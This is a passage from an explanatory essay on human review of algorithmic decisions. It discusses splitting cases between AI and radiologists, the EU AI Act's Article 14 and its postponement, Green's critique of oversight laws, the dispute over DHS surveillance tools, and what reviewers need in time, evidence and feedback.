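All these remedies still require the person to combine the AI's judgement with their own. When people do that badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be better to give most chest X-rays to either the AI or a radiologist alone.

Suppose an AI is confident about 600 scans out of 1,000 and unsure about 400.

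| | Confident cases (600) | Unsure cases (400) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97% right | 70% right | 862 |
| Radiologist alone | 90% right | 80% right | 860 |
| AI takes the confident cases, radiologist the rest | 97% right | 80% right | 902 |

Splitting the scans between the AI and the radiologists produces 40 more correct readings than the better of the two would alone, and no radiologist has to weigh the AI's advice. The split works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It also leaves 18 mistakes among the AI's 600 scans that no radiologist will see, so the hospital should have someone read a random sample of those scans to check that the error rate isn't rising.

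Allocation suits tasks where the AI's data contain nearly everything that matters. Reading a scan may come close to this. In a bail case, the record can look simple when the defendant has a new job or a sick child that is missing from the tool's data, and an automatic decision would give nobody a chance to mention it. The law can also limit fully automatic decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts, with several exceptions, decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing.

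### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human review of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, welfare and criminal justice. Under Article 14, the supplier must deliver such a system in a form that enables reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

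The AI Act requires suppliers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias. This duty doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers accept fewer wrong answers. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty would be hard to enforce and that, because it focuses on suppliers, it doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time the reviewer has for each case.

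Compliance is also hard to test, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. An inspector can easily check that a screen has an override button. To find out whether reviewers use it well, the inspector would need to give them cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong, and record which of the system's answers they accept.

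As of December 2026, these duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards as one reason. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

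The same regulation weakened a training duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support AI literacy. This change may matter less for AI-assisted decisions than the delay to Article 14, because the evidence that general training prevents overreliance is weak.

### Green's case against relying on human review

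Laws that make a person responsible for checking an algorithm assume that the person can do so. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents about government algorithms and found little empirical support for this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. Fourteen emphasise the reviewer's discretion. Seven require "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely.

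Green's first objection is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In London, police officers using live face recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges depart from risk scores more readily, but often to detain people whom the tool would release. Part of the difficulty is that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

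The rules can also be contradictory. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the reoffending score, when sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green argues that the score has no purpose if it is never allowed to change a sentence, because it can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

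The second objection is that human review can let an agency take credit for a system's successes while blaming the reviewer for its failures. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face-recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, yet its leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for precision but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

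Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable before using it for an important decision. It would also need evidence that the planned form of review works and that staff decide better with the algorithm than without it. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine the case and had approved it. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

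### What a reviewer can still add

Much of the evidence against human review comes from experiments in which reviewers had no information beyond what the algorithm used. Reviewers in real institutions sometimes have more, as Allegheny County's child-welfare workers and the better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study seem to have had. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but contrasts it with studies that found worse outcomes.

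Green argues that if an algorithm leaves out something important, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That works for facts the agency can list in advance, such as income, but less well for a caller's motive or a sudden illness, because the next case may depend on something nobody thought to record. If an agency had to give up every incomplete tool, it would have none left, and it would lose some that improve decisions on average. Reviewers often do better to ask whether a case involves information that was unavailable to the tool, which is easier to judge than whether the tool's prediction is right.

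A reviewer also gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. A man who loses his benefits because a database has confused him with someone else can show an official his identity documents. Without an appeal, he would have no remedy. Green objects that many people don't know how to appeal and that the harm continues while they wait, so appeals shouldn't be the only safeguard.

Another reason to keep a person in charge is that an official who signs a decision can be asked to explain it. It is fair to hold that official responsible for ignoring a document in the file, but not for a hidden fault in software that someone else chose. An agency can avoid blaming the wrong person by recording who approved the system and its cut-off, as well as who decided each case.

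### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

In the United States, the presence of a human reviewer can affect which safeguards a system needs. A White House policy of April 2025 sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must assess such a system's effects, train its users, let the people affected appeal and allow the public to comment, though officials can waive these requirements.

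The policy presumes that several Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tools are high-impact, but the department decided they were not because staff did not rely fully on the output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it. Froude is an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, and the article is an opinion piece.

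One of the tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it classifies a moving object as likely to be a person. DHS says the tower "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

Froude's general objection is too broad, since advice can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. In Dane County, seeing a risk score changed the judge's decisions only slightly. The tower is a stronger example because the system still determines where an agent looks, even if the agent can look at the picture and dismiss an alert about a cow. To help establish whether the tower's alerts are a principal basis for sending agents out, DHS could count how many patrols begin with an alert and how often agents dismiss one after looking at the image.

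Under this reading of the policy, DHS can also cite human review as a reason to skip the training and appeals that would make the review more effective. A reviewer who makes the final decision needs those safeguards at least as much as one who the agency says relies on the system.

### What a reviewer would need

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. Suppose an agency's system processes 1,000 benefit claims a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every claim would take about 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. Two reviewers splitting the claims would have about 58 seconds for each. They would do better to check 96 claims properly, choosing some at random and the rest because the system was unsure or the claimant had objected.

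Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A benefits reviewer should have the original documents and be able to call the claimant. The screen should also list what the system doesn't take into account.

None of this helps if reviewers believe, as the appeals officials in Idaho did, that they can't act on what they find. An agency can require written reasons for an override, but if accepting the system's answer takes one click and rejecting it takes half an hour, busy staff will have a strong incentive to accept. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides would remove some of that incentive. Reviewers should also be able to report a repeated fault to someone who can suspend the system.

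Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out, including when they accepted the system's advice. Where outcomes take months or are never known, the agency can mix in old cases with known answers, including some the system got wrong, and afterwards tell reviewers which errors they missed. The agency can also use the results to measure how often reviewers accept right and wrong advice. If reviewers still miss most of the errors when they have enough time and information, the agency can't rely on them as a safeguard and should, as Green recommends, improve the system or stop using it.
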